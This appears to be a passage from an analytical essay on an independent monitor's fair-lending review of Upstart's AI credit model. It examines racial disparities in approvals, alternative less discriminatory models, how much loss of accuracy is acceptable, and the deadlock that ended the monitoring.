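In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants were less likely to be approved than white applicants, and women less likely than men, but only the ratio of Black to white approval rates was below 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were more likely to be approved than their comparison groups. The monitor found the same problem for Black applicants in the third quarter, and Upstart's own figures showed it again in early 2022.

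Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some disparities in interest rates, all below the 0.30 threshold. The parties' joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), wrongly reports that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

Upstart called the lower approval rates for Black applicants an industry-wide challenge that came from decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be true, but it would not by itself excuse the company's decisions, just as past inequity did not excuse Duke Power's diploma rule.

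Upstart prefers to compare its model with a traditional one. Hoopes, its head of public policy, gives figures for 2023 in which Upstart's model could approve 116% more Black applicants than the traditional model, and 101% more applicants overall. Because approvals would roughly double for applicants overall, the disparity would narrow only slightly. If the traditional model had approved Black applicants at 0.70 times the overall rate, Upstart's would have approved them at about 0.75 times. The comparison also doesn't show whether Upstart could have used a less discriminatory version of its own model, which is the question at the third step of the test.

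### The search for an alternative

The monitor built a copy of Upstart's prediction model and used an optimisation program to look for inputs to drop. For each promising combination, it adjusted the training settings and trained a new model. It planned to retrain good candidates inside Upstart's own system to check that the results did not depend on the copy.

The monitor discarded most candidate models because they were too inaccurate or did not narrow the disparity enough. It examined two closely, mainly using a random sample of 100,000 applicants from early 2021. Upstart's measure of error combines mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment, and its details are confidential.

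| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, and at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor considered Model 2 likely to be a viable alternative because its error was within 10 points of the baseline's. The monitor would not have recommended Model 4, whose error was outside that range.

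Upstart would have gained from either model, because it collects a fee for each accepted loan. The losses would have fallen on the banks and investors that fund the loans, though Upstart depends on their money. An auditor who had set the tolerable loss at 1% of profit would have rejected Model 2 on these figures.

But the profit estimates assume that the baseline's predictions are correct. If the baseline puts an applicant's risk of default at 20% and Model 2 puts it at 15%, the calculation uses 20%, which biases it against the alternative. The monitor knew the baseline was inaccurate, because all three models had predicted too many defaults among borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, with Model 4 overpredicting the least.

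The monitor also compared the models on default alone. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline at every level of risk, whereas Model 4 missed more of them but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay. Model 2's extra error may therefore have come mostly from its predictions of early repayment, which costs investors interest but does not make a borrower a bad risk. The F1 score is not enough to confirm this, because it measures only how well a model labels defaulters, not the accuracy of the exact probabilities that Upstart uses to set interest rates.

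The missing second step matters here. If a court agreed with Bartlett and colleagues that only creditworthiness can justify a disparity in lending, accuracy in predicting early repayment would not count, and Upstart would have had much less reason to reject Model 2. The monitor noted that the law on this point is unsettled but accepted both kinds of prediction as probably legitimate.

By the time the monitor finished its analysis, Upstart had updated the baseline. There was little point in replacing a model no longer in use, so the monitor never recommended that Upstart adopt Model 2. The third report instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current model and to later updates.

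### How close is close enough

According to the joint announcement, the final dispute was over one model, which Upstart rejected as too inaccurate before offering its own alternative. The final report describes a broader disagreement about how to decide whether any alternative performs well enough.

Both sides began with the same test. Upstart divides its past loans into batches, trains the model on all but one, and measures its error on the batch left out. It repeats this for each batch and averages the results. The monitor used the variation between five batches to estimate the standard error of the baseline's average, which was 10 points. A new set of batches would therefore have about a 68% chance of giving an average within 10 points of the original. The monitor would accept an alternative whose average error fell within that range.

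Upstart instead tests both models on the same 15 or more batches and looks at the difference between their results on each one. An invented example with five batches shows why the two methods can give different results.

| Batch | Baseline's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
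| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The baseline's standard error is about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart would reject the alternative because it did worse than the baseline on every batch.

The monitor reasoned that Upstart, when it launches a model, knowingly accepts the risk that the error could be several points higher than expected, so it can hardly say that an alternative with a similar likely range of error fails to meet its needs. The monitor also feared that insisting on equal accuracy would make testing pointless. Developers choose the baseline because it does best on their chosen measure, so nearly every alternative will look slightly worse. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, told American Banker in *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) that lenders are probably fooling themselves if they expect half a percentage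 point on such a measure to decide whether they make a profit.

Upstart answered that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because investors who lose money will invest elsewhere. Hoopes told American Banker that bank regulators had shown no sign of accepting less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the careless lending before the mortgage crisis. The concern about accuracy is reasonable in general, but it applies poorly to Model 2, which identified defaulters as well as the baseline did.

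Upstart has the better statistical method. A batch of unusually unpredictable borrowers raises both models' errors, so variation between batches is weak evidence of which model is better. The monitor's range also depends on the number of batches. With 15 batches instead of five, it would have shrunk to about 5 points, and Model 2, at 4.8, would barely have passed. The monitor considered 5 points too narrow because repeated batches reuse the same loans. A range based on 95% confidence would have extended 20 points on each side, and Model 4 would have passed despite its estimated 12.2% loss of profit.

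Still, Upstart's method measures only whether a loss exists, while the legal test also depends on whether the loss matters. With enough loans, Upstart could reject an alternative over a trivial loss. Its standard is close to the "equally effective" rule that HUD declined to adopt in 2013. It would be better to measure the difference as Upstart does and compare it with a tolerance both sides set in advance. In the invented example, the true difference is probably between 4 and 6 points, so the alternative would pass if the tolerance were 8 points and fail if it were 3.

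Upstart's own practice suggests a strict tolerance. It typically replaces its model only if the new one reduces the average error by at least one point, so it evidently considers a one-point gain worth an update. Switching to Model 2 would have meant giving up nearly five points. The monitor would reply that such gains may not last once the model is used on new borrowers.

### Evidence that could have settled the dispute

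The monitor examined whether small differences in error found in testing persist in practice. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five batches.

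This result supports the monitor only weakly, because it covers one later quarter and a simplified version of Upstart's model. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to choose which inputs to drop, so the later loans were not a fully independent test of the alternative model. Repeating the test over many quarters, with the full model and inputs chosen using only earlier data, would have shown whether the difference disappears.

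Even that would have covered only people whom Upstart had already approved. To learn about the others, Upstart could have lent to a random sample of applicants whom the alternative would approve and the baseline would reject. Suppose the baseline predicts that 20% of them would default and the alternative predicts 15%. About 430 loans would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. At $12,000 each, Upstart's average loan in 2017, the loans would total about $5.2 million. If the baseline were right, the additional defaults would cost at most about $260,000 in principal, far less than the limit on the monitor's fees. However, the loans ran for three or five years, so the full results would have taken years to arrive.

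Upstart's records of earlier decisions could also have helped. If it had kept models in use after their error rose by five points, or had accepted the same increase to save money or simplify the model, it could hardly call that loss of accuracy unacceptable when the benefit went to Black applicants. None of this evidence would establish how much loss the law tolerates, but it would have allowed the dispute to be about money rather than error points.

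### What Upstart changed

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every update and searches for alternatives whenever a group's ratio falls significantly below 0.90. It also developed a search method called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training.

Upstart says its new method can substantially reduce disparities. The monitor did not check this, because the parties had reached an impasse and the monitoring was ending. Citing operating costs, Upstart plans to use the new method to reduce disparities only when a ratio is below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method throughout if it works. Even an improved search would achieve little if Upstart rejected every alternative that was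 measurably less accurate.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which ECOA allows lenders to create for disadvantaged groups. The programme would have offered lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, if partner banks chose to take part. The monitor and the two groups declined to endorse it but gave no view on its merits.

### Cost, delay and deadlock

The limit of $1.75 million is far more than the few thousand dollars a lender might spend on retraining its own model 60 times. Part of the difference came from the safeguards for Upstart's confidential information, which Relman Colfax found made the tests much slower and more laborious than a company's internal tests. Having the company run the search and the auditor check a sample of the work would usually be cheaper.

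The parties planned seven periodic reports between October 2021 and October 2023, but the monitor published only three after its initial report. By the time its third report appeared, the applications on which it had tested Model 2 were about a year and a half old. An auditor needs a faster way to deal with model updates. Model 2 was partly a list of inputs to drop, so Upstart could have dropped the same inputs from its new model and compared the results before launching it.

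The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, was also monitoring Upstart for part of this time. It had given the company a no-action letter, a statement that it did not intend to bring a fair lending case over the model. In exchange, Upstart had to report its test results and research less discriminatory models. The Bureau ended the letter in June 2022 at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its models without additional review, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022).

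Upstart gave the monitor unusually good access, but the public got much less. Outsiders cannot tell whether the approval ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60, or whether 4.8 points is a large share of the baseline's error. Publishing ranges, such as "between 0.80 and 0.90", would have protected most of Upstart's secrets and let others judge how serious the disparity was.

The agreement committed Upstart to adopting alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" but did not define that phrase or name anyone to interpret it. The parties could have agreed on a tolerable loss of predictiveness before the search began, or appointed an arbitrator. Because they did neither, each side could hold its position until the monitoring ended.

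The monitor and the parties asked regulators to explain how close an alternative model's performance must be to the original's. The Bureau has since removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, including the commentary that the monitor had used as the basis for its standard. Unless a state regulator sets a new standard, the question is left to the courts, where a plaintiff would first have to obtain the kind of access that Upstart gave Relman Colfax voluntarily.
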